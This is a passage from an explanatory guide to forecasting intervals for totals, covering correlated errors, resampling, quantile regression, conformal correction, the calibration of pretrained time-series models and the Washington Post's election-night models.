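error of unit i = s[√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ]

Any two units then have a correlation of ρ, and a draw for 2,000 units takes a few thousand operations instead of four million.

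Groups add one more number, as in the Post's Senate model. It is tempting to keep the strong correlations within groups and drop the weak ones between them, but the weak ones can matter more. Take 100 units in ten groups of ten, with correlations of 0.2 within a group and 0.03 between groups. The variance factor is

1 + 9 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.03 = 5.5

The weak correlations contribute more than the strong ones (2.7 versus 1.8) because each unit is paired with 90 other units outside its group and only nine inside it. Leaving out the weak correlations would reduce the coverage of a nominal 90% interval to 76%.

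Common factors allow units to respond differently to the same influence. An election model might have one factor for the country, one for cities and one for regions with many older voters, and give each precinct its own sensitivity to each factor. With three sensitivities and a variance for each precinct, 2,000 precincts need 8,000 numbers instead of two million. Four elections are still too few to determine 8,000 numbers, so the forecaster would have to tie the sensitivities to known traits such as population density.

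Fosdick and Raftery used traits in the same way, but their traits described pairs of countries. Because they had at most 11 five-year periods, and far fewer for many pairs, they modelled each correlation as a constant plus an amount for each of three traits: sharing a border, having had the same colonial ruler after 1945 and belonging to the same region. For two countries with fewer than five births per woman, the constant was 0.11. A shared border added 0.26, a common ruler 0.05 and a common region 0.09.

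The resulting matrices were often invalid because they gave some combination of countries a negative variance. Fosdick and Raftery repaired each invalid matrix by computing its eigenvalues (the variances along its independent directions), setting the negative ones to zero and rebuilding the matrix. They then rescaled the diagonal to one so that the forecasts for single countries stayed the same.

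Fosdick and Raftery tested regional forecasts for four five-year periods from 1990 to 2010. With independent errors, the nominal 80%, 90% and 95% intervals covered 68%, 78% and 89% of the outcomes. Including the correlations raised coverage to 75%, 84% and 94%, so the intervals were still somewhat too narrow. The test probably overstates the improvement slightly, because there were too few earlier data and the correlations had to be estimated from data up to 2010, which included the test periods.

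### Resampling whole periods

A forecaster can avoid choosing a structure by reusing the pattern of errors from whole past periods. Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (2022), in *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, did this for the 24 hourly electricity prices of the next day, with a method called the Schaake shuffle after a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service. Hours take the place of units, and the method works in the same way for counts:

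1. For each unit, list as many equally spaced quantiles of its forecast as there are past periods.
2. For each past period, rank every unit's error among that unit's own past errors.
3. Build one simulated outcome from each past period, giving each unit the quantile whose rank it had in that period.
4. Add up the units in each simulated outcome and take the quantiles of the totals.

The worked example has seven past days and four hours. On the first day, the errors for the four hours ranked lowest, second lowest, lowest and second lowest, so the first simulated day combines four low prices (6.1, 31.6, 27.2 and 36.5), which add up to 101.4. The seven simulated totals have a standard deviation of 52, compared with 30 if the hours were independent.

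Grothe and colleagues forecast a weighted sum of the 24 hourly German prices in 2016 and 2017, using the previous 90 days to estimate how the hours move together. Their nominal 93.3% intervals covered 93.3% of the daily prices. The same hourly forecasts covered only 54.8% when the hours were treated as independent. Taking the range from the past 90 daily prices, without forecasting the hours, gave 89%. The history of the total alone therefore provided most of the gain over independence, but it would be of no use for a customer with a different daily pattern of consumption.

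The method needs no matrix and keeps any link between units that appears in the data, including a tendency to fail together only on extreme days. But it produces only as many outcomes as there are past periods. Ninety days are enough for a rough 5% quantile, but four elections are too few.

Joint simulation also depends on the forecasts for the individual units. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* uses a Gaussian copula, which joins separate forecasts through a matrix of correlations, and warns that if the unit intervals are too wide, the total's interval will typically be too wide as well. *CoCopula* (2026) therefore recalibrates the interval for the total output of a fleet of renewable energy sites after the copula has combined the sites' forecasts.

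### Conditioning on the first results

Simulated outcomes can also replace the updating formula that the Post had so much trouble with. *What Do We Know at 7 PM on Election Night?* (Gelman and Silver, 2010) started from 10,000 simulations of the 2008 US presidential election, each with a result for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The simulated errors were correlated, so a candidate who beat the forecast in Ohio tended to beat it elsewhere. Before any votes were counted, Barack Obama won in 96% of the simulations.

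Updating the forecast meant keeping only the simulations that matched the early results. Polls in Virginia, Indiana, Georgia, South Carolina and Kentucky closed at 7 p.m., and the forecast had John McCain ahead by an average of 5.7 percentage points across the five. In 2,800 of the simulations, the average was within one point of that figure, and Obama won all 2,800, so early results that matched the forecast would have removed nearly all the remaining doubt. If McCain had led by 12 points instead, Obama's chance of winning would have dropped to 60%.

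The actual average was a McCain lead of 4.7 points, so the election was effectively over. But viewers couldn't have known this, because the television networks reported partial counts, not final margins. Gelman and Silver suggested that the networks also show how the same precincts had voted last time. This would help with the Post's problem of rural precincts reporting first, but not if cities and the countryside swing by different amounts.

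Filtering works for any distribution and needs no matrix inversion, but each added condition discards more simulations. Gelman and Silver matched the average of five states, within a margin, because few simulations would have matched every state separately. With hundreds of precincts reporting, filtering on each one might leave no simulations, and a forecaster would need to use the updating formula or filter on a summary such as the average swing so far.

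The correlations also determine what we can infer from early results. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) varied the weight that governs the correlation between states from 0.51 to 0.99, around a default of 0.75. When the state correlations could not account for a nationwide polling miss, the model attributed it to other national terms. Some of these terms describe how pollsters work, and the model drops them when it predicts the vote, so the forecast could miss a real change in support.

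## Estimating the quantiles directly by regression

Quantile regression fits the limits of the interval directly to past totals, so a forecaster with a good record of them does not need to model how the units behave or how they vary together. The Washington Post adopted this method after its trouble with covariance matrices.

### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression finds the mean because it minimises squared errors. To find a quantile instead, the forecaster only has to change the penalty. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the pinball loss is

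τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the forecaster gives 450 as the 90% quantile of the number of patients. If 500 patients join, the outcome is 50 above the forecast and the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45. If 400 join, the outcome is 50 below and the loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. At the 50% level, errors in either direction are weighted equally, so the loss is half the absolute error and the best forecast is the median.

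To see why the loss is lowest at the quantile, raise the forecast by one patient, from q to q + 1. The loss goes up by 0.1 if the outcome is q or less, and down by 0.9 if it is more. The expected change is

0.1 × P(Y ≤ q) − 0.9 × P(Y > q) = P(Y ≤ q) − 0.9

Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected loss as long as the probability of an outcome at or below it is less than 0.9. The expected loss stops falling at the 90% quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

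The penalty can also be a real cost. *$t_0$* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who stocks up to the 90% quantile of demand and expects to run short one time in ten. This policy is cheapest for a shop that loses nine times as much on each unit it is short as on each unit left over.

### Lines, trees and networks

Koenker and Bassett introduced linear quantile regression in 1978. Each quantile is a constant plus a weighted sum of predictors, and the computer chooses the weights that give the lowest total pinball loss over the past cases. If x is the simple forecast at the current rate, the fitted equations for a trial might be

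5% quantile = 30 + 0.75x

95% quantile = −10 + 1.25x

For a simple forecast of x = 400 patients, the 90% interval runs from 330 to 490. It extends further above the forecast (90 patients) than below it (70), and it widens as the forecast grows. The forecaster did not have to specify the asymmetry or the widening. The fitted line also stays where it is if an outcome already above it moves further up, so one extreme trial cannot pull the limit up with it. However, the line does not show how far beyond it the missed outcomes will fall.

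Straight lines fit poorly when predictors interact, for instance if a rival trial matters only in small countries. Random forests can handle such interactions. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts a random sample of the past cases into small groups with similar predictors. The usual forest predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes in the groups it falls into. Meinshausen realised in 2006 that these groups also show how the outcomes are distributed, as Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025) explain in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*. A quantile regression forest keeps the whole distribution of outcomes in each group, averages these distributions over the trees and calculates the quantiles from the result. It can never give a limit above the highest outcome in its data, which matters if totals are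 growing.

Gradient boosting also uses trees, but it builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of those before. It can minimise the pinball loss directly. A neural network can also minimise this loss directly, using a flexible curve in place of the linear equation.

### The procedure for a total

A company with 50 finished trials could produce an interval for the 20-site trial as follows:

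1. Make the total over the whole horizon the target, here the number of patients who join between day 100 and day 300.
2. For each past trial, record that total together with the predictors as they stood on day 100, such as the count so far, the number of open sites and the recent trend.
3. Divide the total by the exposure planned on that day. Twenty sites over 200 days make 4,000 site-days, so 400 patients are 0.1 per site-day.
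4. Fit a separate equation for each quantile, for example at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.
5. Apply the equations to the new trial, multiply by its planned exposure and put any quantiles that cross back in order.

Taking ten forecast dates from each of the 50 trials would produce 500 rows of data, but rows from the same trial share most of their random variation, so they would provide much less evidence than 500 independent rows.

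Scaling makes large and small trials comparable, but on its own it assumes that both have the same percentage uncertainty. If sites share a 10% error, the right interval is ± 87 (22% of the forecast) for the 20-site trial and ± 682 (17%) for the 200-site trial. An equation fitted only to 20-site trials would give the 200-site trial ± 870. Adding exposure as a predictor lets the regression account for the difference, provided the past trials vary in size.

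Quantiles can cross because the regression fits each one separately. The two lines above meet at x = 80. For a trial with a simple forecast of 60 patients, they give a 5% quantile of 75 and a 95% quantile of 65, which is impossible. Sorting the two values always reduces their combined pinball loss, by the difference in levels times the size of the overlap. Here that is 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the outcome. But the sorted interval, 65 to 75, does not contain the simple forecast. A crossing usually means that the new case lies outside the range of the past ones, which sorting cannot fix.

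A neural network can be designed so that its quantiles never cross. In *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the network output the lowest quantile and the step from each quantile to the next. They pass each step through log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive, and add the steps cumulatively to the lowest quantile. In six groups of patients, the method's intervals came closer to nominal coverage than those of competing methods. They built it for survival times, but the same construction would work for counts.

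### Jittering small counts

Small counts cause a different difficulty, because their quantiles move in jumps. If a site's patient count over ten days follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the 90% quantile is 2. It is still 2 when the mean is 1.1. A regression that assumes the predictors have a smooth effect therefore has no change to estimate until the quantile jumps to 3.

Machado and Santos Silva proposed a remedy called jittering in 2005. The forecaster adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every past count, which spreads each whole number evenly over the interval above it. The quantiles of the jittered counts change smoothly. In the example, the 90% quantile rises from 2.89 to almost 3.00 as the mean goes from 1 to 1.1. After fitting, the forecaster rounds the predicted quantile up to the next whole number and subtracts one, which gives 2 in both cases. Because the random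 numbers add noise, Machado and Santos Silva repeat the procedure with new random numbers and average the fitted coefficients. For a total near 400, the jumps are too small to matter and the forecaster can skip jittering.

### What past totals contain

A forecaster who estimates the quantiles of the total directly doesn't need to specify a distribution, a dispersion parameter or a covariance matrix. If a rival trial once drew patients away from every site in an earlier trial, the earlier trial's low total is in the data and lowers the estimated 5% quantile.

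Fitting the regression to single sites provides more data, since 50 trials with 20 sites each contain 1,000 sites, but the site quantiles cannot be added to get the quantiles of the total. In the 20-site trial with a shared 10% error, the expected count at each site is 20 patients with a standard deviation of 8, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are about 7 and 33. Adding these over the sites gives a range from 137 to 663, but the correct interval is 313 to 487. The sum would be right only if all the sites reached their limits together. Similarly, the upper limits for twenty periods of ten days do not add up to the upper limit for 200 days. To get from sites to a total, the forecaster still has to simulate correlated errors.

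Estimating limits far out in the tails requires many past cases. Suppose a company has only ten comparable trials, and the two highest totals were 445 and 480. For the 90% quantile, every forecast between those two numbers has the same pinball loss, so the data don't determine a single estimate. For the 95% quantile, the loss is lowest at 480. But the next trial has a one in eleven chance of exceeding the highest of the ten, so 480 is a 91% limit on average. Even without predictors, it takes 19 past trials for the highest total to be a 95% limit on average.

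More data of the same kind also can't help the regression account for a shock that none of the data contains. A company whose past trials all ended before 2020 has no record of a trial interrupted by a pandemic, so its estimated 5% quantile makes no allowance for one. Someone using simulation could at least add such an event by judgment.

### Too many predictors

Even with ordinary data and the right equation, quantile regression tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for linear equations. With d predictors and n past cases, the fitted quantile at a level α above one half covers about

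α − (α − ½) × d/n

With ten cases per predictor, a 90% quantile estimated by regression covers about 86% of outcomes. The proof assumes that the predictors are normally distributed and that the numbers of predictors and cases are both large, with many more cases than predictors.

Coverage falls because errors in the weights make the limit too high for some trials and too low for others, and a limit that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains. Suppose a total has a mean of 400, a standard deviation of 39 and a correct 90% quantile of 450. If the regression puts the limit at 462 for half of such trials and at 438 for the rest, coverage is 94.4% in the first half and 83.5% in the second, or 89% overall. The loss is larger than the gain because outcomes are more common just below the correct limit than just above it.

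For a company with 50 past trials and five predictors, the formula gives 90.5% coverage for a 95% quantile. If the lower limit falls short in the same way, as Bai and colleagues expect, the nominal 90% interval would cover about 81%, no better than the Poisson-gamma plug-in interval. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is for large samples and 50 cases are few.

Bai and colleagues also fitted 90% quantiles to six real data sets, with linear equations and with two neural networks, one with 64 units per layer and one with 512. The table shows the percentage of new outcomes at or below the fitted quantile.

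| Data | Cases per predictor | Linear | Network, 64 units | Network, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 16 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 |
| School achievement in Tennessee | 44 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| Medical expenditure, three surveys | 90 to 101 | 90.0 to 90.1 | 83.8 to 86.5 | 73.1 to 80.8 |
| Bike rentals | 484 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 |

The linear equations did well, and the networks did worse the larger they were and the fewer cases they were trained on. When Bai and colleagues trained only the last layer of the larger network and left the rest at its random starting values, coverage returned to between 88% and 90%, so the network's flexibility seems to have caused the poor coverage.

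The formula may overstate undercoverage for linear equations on real data. When Bai and colleagues cut one medical survey to five cases per predictor, coverage was 87%, whereas the formula gives 82%. Perhaps many of the 139 predictors overlap, so the effective number is smaller. They also proved that an equation with far more predictors than cases can have coverage of only about 50%, whatever level the forecaster asked for.

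### Trees in simulations, in shops and in power grids

The evidence on random forests is mixed. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated 1,080 data sets across 108 scenarios and computed 80% intervals. With the standard software settings, coverage averaged 80.3% but ranged from 69.8% to 90.4% between data sets. Forecasters usually tune a forest, for example by choosing how small its groups may get, to minimise the squared error of its central forecast. This made the limits worse, with the 10% quantile measurably off its level in 78 of the 108 scenarios, compared with 71 under the standard settings. When Berkowitz and colleagues instead tuned each limit for its own coverage, that number fell to 13, and the coverage of the intervals ranged from 70.8% to 88.6%.

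A much simpler method performed as well. It adds and subtracts a fixed margin around the forest's central forecast, based on the size of the errors when each case is predicted only by trees that were not trained on it. Its coverage ranged from 72.9% to 87.2%, with slightly narrower intervals. The simulated errors had the same spread everywhere, which suits a fixed margin, so this is not a fair comparison for data whose spread changes. The result suggests that quantile regression is worth its extra complexity only where the width of the interval needs to vary.

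Much of the reputation of boosted trees in this field comes from the M5 competition of 2020. Entrants forecast nine quantiles of daily sales at Walmart, up to 28 days ahead, for 42,840 series that ranged from one product in one shop to the total for all shops. Because adding the quantiles of individual series does not generally give the quantiles of their total, entrants had to supply them separately at every level. The organisers ranked the entries by pinball loss, and David Lander and Russ Wolfinger won with gradient-boosted trees.

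As with any average score, a low pinball loss does not prove that a model is calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on blood glucose readings. ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series, was the best calibrated according to a score based on pinball loss, but not according to a direct check of how often outcomes fell below each quantile.

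Tree methods can also fail badly outside simulations. In the energy forecasts of *FETS Benchmark* (2026), the coverage of nominal 80% intervals from XGBoost, a popular boosting program, was typically 49 percentage points too low. For random forests it was 79 points too low, so the intervals contained almost none of the outcomes. *FETS Benchmark* attributes the failures to the calibration rather than the models themselves, and refits both methods with a correction based on held-out errors. The results probably differ from the simulations partly because the simulated cases were independent draws from one fixed process, whereas energy demand changes over time.

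### Pretrained models

Someone running a first trial, with only a 100-day record, has no past cases to fit a quantile regression to. They can instead use a pretrained time-series model, a large neural network that has been trained on a huge collection of series from many fields and can forecast a new series from its history alone. Many of these models output quantiles, which they learn by minimising the pinball loss.

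Google released TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, in August 2026. According to Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, it returns nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so its widest possible interval is 80%. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) had to leave the models' own intervals out of a comparison at the 95% level for the same reason. Some other models provide quantiles outside the 10% to 90% range.

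In the first tests, Adler and colleagues measured the average gap between the nominal and actual levels of nine quantiles for five pretrained models. The gap was near or below 5 percentage points on five of six data sets, which included online reviews, shop sales and daily crime. ARIMA and a conventional neural network did worse, mostly with intervals that were too wide. On the sixth data set, monthly patent data, every model's intervals were too narrow.

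*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 55 sets of series, with less reassuring results. Models that output quantiles directly had an average coverage gap of 5 to 7 points when all the steps of a forecast were counted together. The gap rose to 8 to 10 points when each step was counted separately, because too much coverage at some steps no longer offset too little at others. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, the 90% intervals of a model called Chronos-2 covered 77% of outcomes. The 80% intervals of another model, Sundial, covered only 40% on average.

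The errors also depended on how high or low the forecast was. When one model predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When another predicted slow traffic, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Forecasts tended to be too extreme in both directions, and the errors cancelled in the overall average. They would not cancel for a hospital that reacts only to unusually high forecasts.

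Other tests show how much depends on the series:

- *$t_0$*, which introduces a model of that name, reports the best figures. Over 97 tasks, outcomes fell below each quantile within 1.4 points of the nominal rate, and two ranges between quantiles were too narrow by about 2 points. But these are averages over all the tasks, the kind that can hide opposite errors.
- In *ISOMORPH* (2026), a simulated supply chain, nominal 80% intervals for demand covered 80–84% with the model Moirai, 76–80% with TimesFM and 63–70% with Chronos. For order backlogs and the share of orders filled, coverage with TimesFM swung between 13% and 97% depending on the horizon, and with Chronos it fell as low as 0.5%.
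- Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes, so that the model could not have met them in training. They looked mainly at the accuracy of its central forecasts. Over 12 steps, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and record length, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error somewhere. With four or more seasonal cycles on record, though, an automatic ARIMA model was 21–24% more accurate on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

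The precaution in the last test is important because a model may look well calibrated on a public series if its training data included the values being forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a survey of 401 data sets used to evaluate such models, of which only about 6% had never been part of any model's training data.

Count data cause additional problems. In car-part sales data in which 79% of the values were zero, one model gave negative lower quantiles for slow-selling parts. TimesFM-3 did no better than simple benchmarks for goods that sell only occasionally. Ebrahim and colleagues used pretrained models to forecast a simulated process 25 to 48 steps ahead. The process grows and then levels off, as the running total of an epidemic does, but the models predicted a decline that did not occur.

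Long horizons are generally a weakness. On the 21 sets of series that had both short and long tasks, the average gap for single steps doubled from 7 to 14 points as the average horizon grew from 49 steps to 737. Some models can forecast that far only by treating their own forecasts as data. Adler and colleagues found that all of these models produced intervals that were too narrow, especially those that moved ahead in short blocks.

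Most of these models give separate quantiles for each day or week, and those do not add up to quantiles for the cumulative count. Sundial and Chronos-T5 generate whole future paths, so a forecaster can sum each path and take the quantiles of the sums. But in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, Sundial and the two versions of Chronos-T5 had the largest calibration errors of all 14 models, averaging 10 to 15 points on individual steps, before any summing.

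## Correcting quantile forecasts with held-out errors

Fitted quantiles often lie too close together, as they did for the large neural networks and some of the pretrained models. If the forecaster leaves some past cases out of the fitting, the errors on those cases show how far to move the limits. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of coverage. The algorithm is one of the conformal methods, which *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) traces to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

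### Moving both limits by a ranked error

Suppose the company with 50 finished trials picks 31 of them at random for fitting and holds out the other 19. For a 90% interval, it would then:

1. Fit the 5% and 95% quantiles to the 31 trials.
2. Use the fitted equations to compute an interval for each held-out trial.
3. Give each held-out trial a score, which is either the lower limit minus the outcome or the outcome minus the upper limit, whichever is larger.
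4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. Subtract that score from the lower limit for the new trial and add it to the upper limit.

A trial that missed its interval gets a positive score, equal to the size of the miss. A trial inside its interval gets a negative score, which shows how much room it had. With the two equations from the previous section (30 + 0.75x and −10 + 1.25x), three of the held-out trials might look like this:

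| Simple forecast | Fitted interval | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 330 to 490 | 505 | 15 |
| 360 | 300 to 440 | 278 | 22 |
| 320 | 270 to 390 | 382 | −8 |

Suppose the outcomes of five of the 19 held-out trials fell outside their fitted intervals, with scores of 4, 9, 15, 22 and 41. The fitted intervals covered only 74% of the outcomes. The rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th-smallest score is 22. For a new trial with a simple forecast of 400, the interval widens from 330–490 to 308–512. If that score had been −12, the fitted intervals would have been too wide, and the new one would have shrunk to 342–478. If the trials differ a lot in size, the company should compute the scores in patients per site-day, because a correction of 22 patients matters much more for a small trial than for a large one.

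Widening by 22 would have covered 18 of the 19 held-out trials, or 95%, which is more than the required 90%. The extra allowance is needed because the new trial will also have a score, making 20 in all. If the new trial is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being among the lowest 18.

Under the same rule, a 90% interval needs at least nine held-out trials and a 95% interval at least 19. With eight trials, the rank for a 90% interval would be nine, but there are only eight errors, so only an infinitely wide interval would satisfy the guarantee.

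Moving both limits by the same amount widens the interval unnecessarily if all the misses were on one side, and it does not control the split between high and low misses. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each limit separately, so that each has at most a 5% chance of a miss. In their tests, this version made the intervals 11–13% wider on average.

### Coverage and width on real data

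Romano and colleagues tried the method on 11 data sets, including bike rentals, crime rates and comments on Facebook posts, with 20 random splits of each. The table shows average results for nominal 90% intervals, with widths given as multiples of the average outcome. The fixed-margin methods add and subtract the same held-out error for every prediction.

| Method | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
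| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Ordinary forest, fixed margin | 90.0% | 2.24 |
| Ordinary network, fixed margin | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |

The corrected intervals were the narrowest and had the right coverage. Part of their advantage over the uncorrected intervals came from tuning, because Romano and colleagues also selected the quantile levels automatically before applying the correction. A fixed margin did as well as quantile forests in the simulations of Berkowitz and colleagues, where every case had the same spread, but on these real data sets its intervals had to be more than 50% wider.

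When no two scores are equal, coverage with n held-out cases can exceed 90% by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 5 percentage points when n is 19 and about 1 point when n is 100. Small counts produce many equal scores, so coverage can exceed this limit. This is why the corrected forests were too cautious on both sets of Facebook comment counts.

### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one unchanging process are exchangeable. The guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the counts, and the intervals keep their coverage even if the regression is bad, although they will be wide.

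The 90% is an average over all the sets of held-out cases that the forecaster might have drawn. A set that happens to contain few large errors gives limits that are too narrow for every later forecast. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if the cases are independent and have no ties, the coverage that results from different held-out sets follows a beta distribution with a mean of about 90% and a variance of about

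0.9 × 0.1/(n + 2)

With 100 held-out cases, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points, and about one such set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With the 19 trials in the example, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and one set in five gives coverage below 85%. Reducing the standard deviation to one point takes almost 900 cases.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a held-out set gives low coverage. A cautious forecaster can choose a higher rank. With 100 cases, taking the 95th score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage for 94% of held-out sets, but widens the intervals.

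The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over easy and hard cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts it with conditional coverage, which must hold for every value of the predictors. Intervals that meet the guarantee can therefore still contain the true count in quiet weeks but miss it at turning points, as the flu forecasts did.

### When the order matters

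The forecast period always comes after the held-out weeks, so the new and held-out errors are exchangeable only if nothing relevant has changed. If the held-out errors come from a period of flat case numbers and an epidemic then takes off, the new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones. Choosing the held-out weeks at random doesn't help, because they all still precede the forecast period.

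Early data can also be unrepresentative, as on election night, when the first places to finish counting differ from the rest. Survey researchers have a similar problem. *Design-based conformal prediction* explains that ordinary conformal methods don't apply to surveys with designs more complex than a simple random sample, and it adapts newer versions that weight the cases or allow for clusters. But survey researchers know how they drew their sample, while the order in which counties finish counting doesn't come from a sampling design.

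*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) gives up on exchangeability and adjusts the level of the interval after every outcome. If αₜ is the miss rate that the forecaster aims for at step t, the next one is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the target miss rate by 0.9 points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. The target therefore settles only when there are nine hits for every miss.

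This rule makes the long-run miss rate approach 10% however the data change. Adding up the steps shows that after t forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from 10% by (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γt). The target can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, and at 1 it is empty and always misses. With γ = 0.01, the difference is therefore at most about 9 points after 1,000 forecasts and 1 point after 10,000, but the formula gives no useful limit after only 50.

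A larger γ makes the rule react faster but less steadily. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the target miss rate from 10% to below zero, and the next interval is infinitely wide. The rule also can't be updated until the outcome is known. For a forecast of the next 200 days, that means waiting 200 days to learn whether the interval contained the actual count, and by then the rival trial that caused a miss may have closed.

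*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* tested prediction intervals for Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties. The test arranged the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate election night, and tracked coverage over the latest 300 counties. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply where the time zone changed, while the adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. However, the order was a reconstruction, and the test scored single counties instead of state totals.

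The closest recent test for totals is the correction of forecasts of Japan's national disease counts, which also used earlier errors to adjust later forecasts. It worked well, but the counts were weekly, so the forecaster got feedback quickly.

### The Washington Post in 2020

The Washington Post followed its covariance model for Virginia with conformalized quantile regression for the 2020 presidential election. The newspaper wanted to show readers how many votes were outstanding and which way they might go. Its director of engineering, Jeremy Bowers, said in Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) that the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes".

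The Washington Post's *elex-live-model* compared each finished county's result with its result in an earlier election and used demographic features to predict the change in unfinished counties, according to its documentation. Suppose a county gave the Democrats 10,000 votes in 2016. If the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles for the change in similar counties are +5% and +25%, the uncorrected interval for 2020 is 10,500 to 12,500 votes. The model then adjusts these limits using its errors on finished counties that were held out of the fit.

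The early counts usually came from small communities with more in-person voting, so the finished counties were not a representative sample. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models*, Lenny Bronner of the Post and John Cherian, a Stanford doctoral student, dealt with this by calibrating the model on the 2016 results and assuming that a change since 2016 in a finished county would carry over equally to similar counties. As more counties finished, the model relied less on this assumption.

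The published code also lets users check how representative the early counties are. It calculates how wrong the forecast would have been in a past election with results from only the counties that have reported so far. This catches a bias that recurs from one election to the next, but it can't detect a new one, such as one caused by a party's voters switching to postal ballots for the first time.

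On election night, the intervals for Biden's vote extended further above the most likely value than below it, because finished suburban counties had shown that he could do much better than Hillary Clinton had in 2016 but was unlikely to do worse. The model also favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania during the days of counting that followed, and he won all three. These wins are weak evidence of calibration, however, because the same error would have affected all three states.

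Bronner and Cherian had tested the model on every presidential election from 1992 to 2016. Stanford Report says the predictions closely matched the results, but gives no coverage rate. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence about national errors, because it would have covered only seven elections.

The Post couldn't apply the correction directly to national totals because of the same shortage. A 90% interval needs at least nine held-out cases, and seven elections provide at most seven. There are many counties, but their corrected limits can't be added up, for the same reason that site quantiles can't. The Post therefore needed a model of how county errors are correlated. As Cherian and Bronner later described it, the model combined the county regressions through a normal distribution in which every pair of counties had the same correlation.

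The guarantee doesn't hold for a state's interval, because it applies only to a single county drawn from the same population as the finished ones. The state's interval also depends on the assumed correlation and on the normal distribution.

### Rebuilding the model for 2024

The Post changed its method again for the 2024 election. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès call the previous model "unstable" but do not elaborate. They also argue that the distribution of forecast errors changes from one election to the next, and illustrate this with the different patterns of county swings in 2008–2012 and 2012–2016. Such changes are a problem for any model that takes the size of its errors from an earlier election. Cherian and colleagues also blame normal distributions for poor coverage in standard spatial and random-effects models, a criticism that may well apply to the Post's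 own method of forming totals too.

The new model predicts two numbers for each county: the margin between the parties, and the turnout relative to the previous election. Both matter for the state. Suppose county A cast 100,000 votes last time and county B 50,000. If turnout is 110% of that level in A and 90% in B, and the Democrats lead by 20 points in A and trail by 30 in B, their lead across both counties is

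(110,000 × 0.20 − 45,000 × 0.30)/155,000 = 5.5%

If turnout in B is also 110%, the lead falls to 3.3%, although neither county's margin has changed. A formula for the state's interval would have to handle errors in both numbers at once, in a ratio, across dozens of counties.

The central forecast combines two predictions. The first comes from a ridge regression on the county's previous margin, racial composition and education levels, fitted to the counties that have finished counting. Ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero, and it is used because the model is most useful early in the night, when only about 250 counties have reported and the data contain mistakes. The second prediction starts from the votes already counted in a partly finished county and corrects for how late votes in that state differ from early ones. The prediction with the smaller error variance gets more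 weight.

The interval for a state then takes six steps:

1. Predict each finished county from the others and record the error.
2. Fit conformally corrected quantiles to these errors at every level from 1% to 99%, separately for groups of counties that have differed in spread in the past. This gives a whole distribution of errors for each group.
3. Convert each county's error to its percentile in that distribution.
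4. Draw from these percentiles, with replacement, to create an artificial set of results for the finished counties, and refit the prediction rule to it.
5. Draw new errors for the outstanding counties, and compare the state margin they produce with the one that the refitted rule predicts. The difference is one simulated forecast error.
6. Repeat the last two steps many times and add the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated errors to the forecast.

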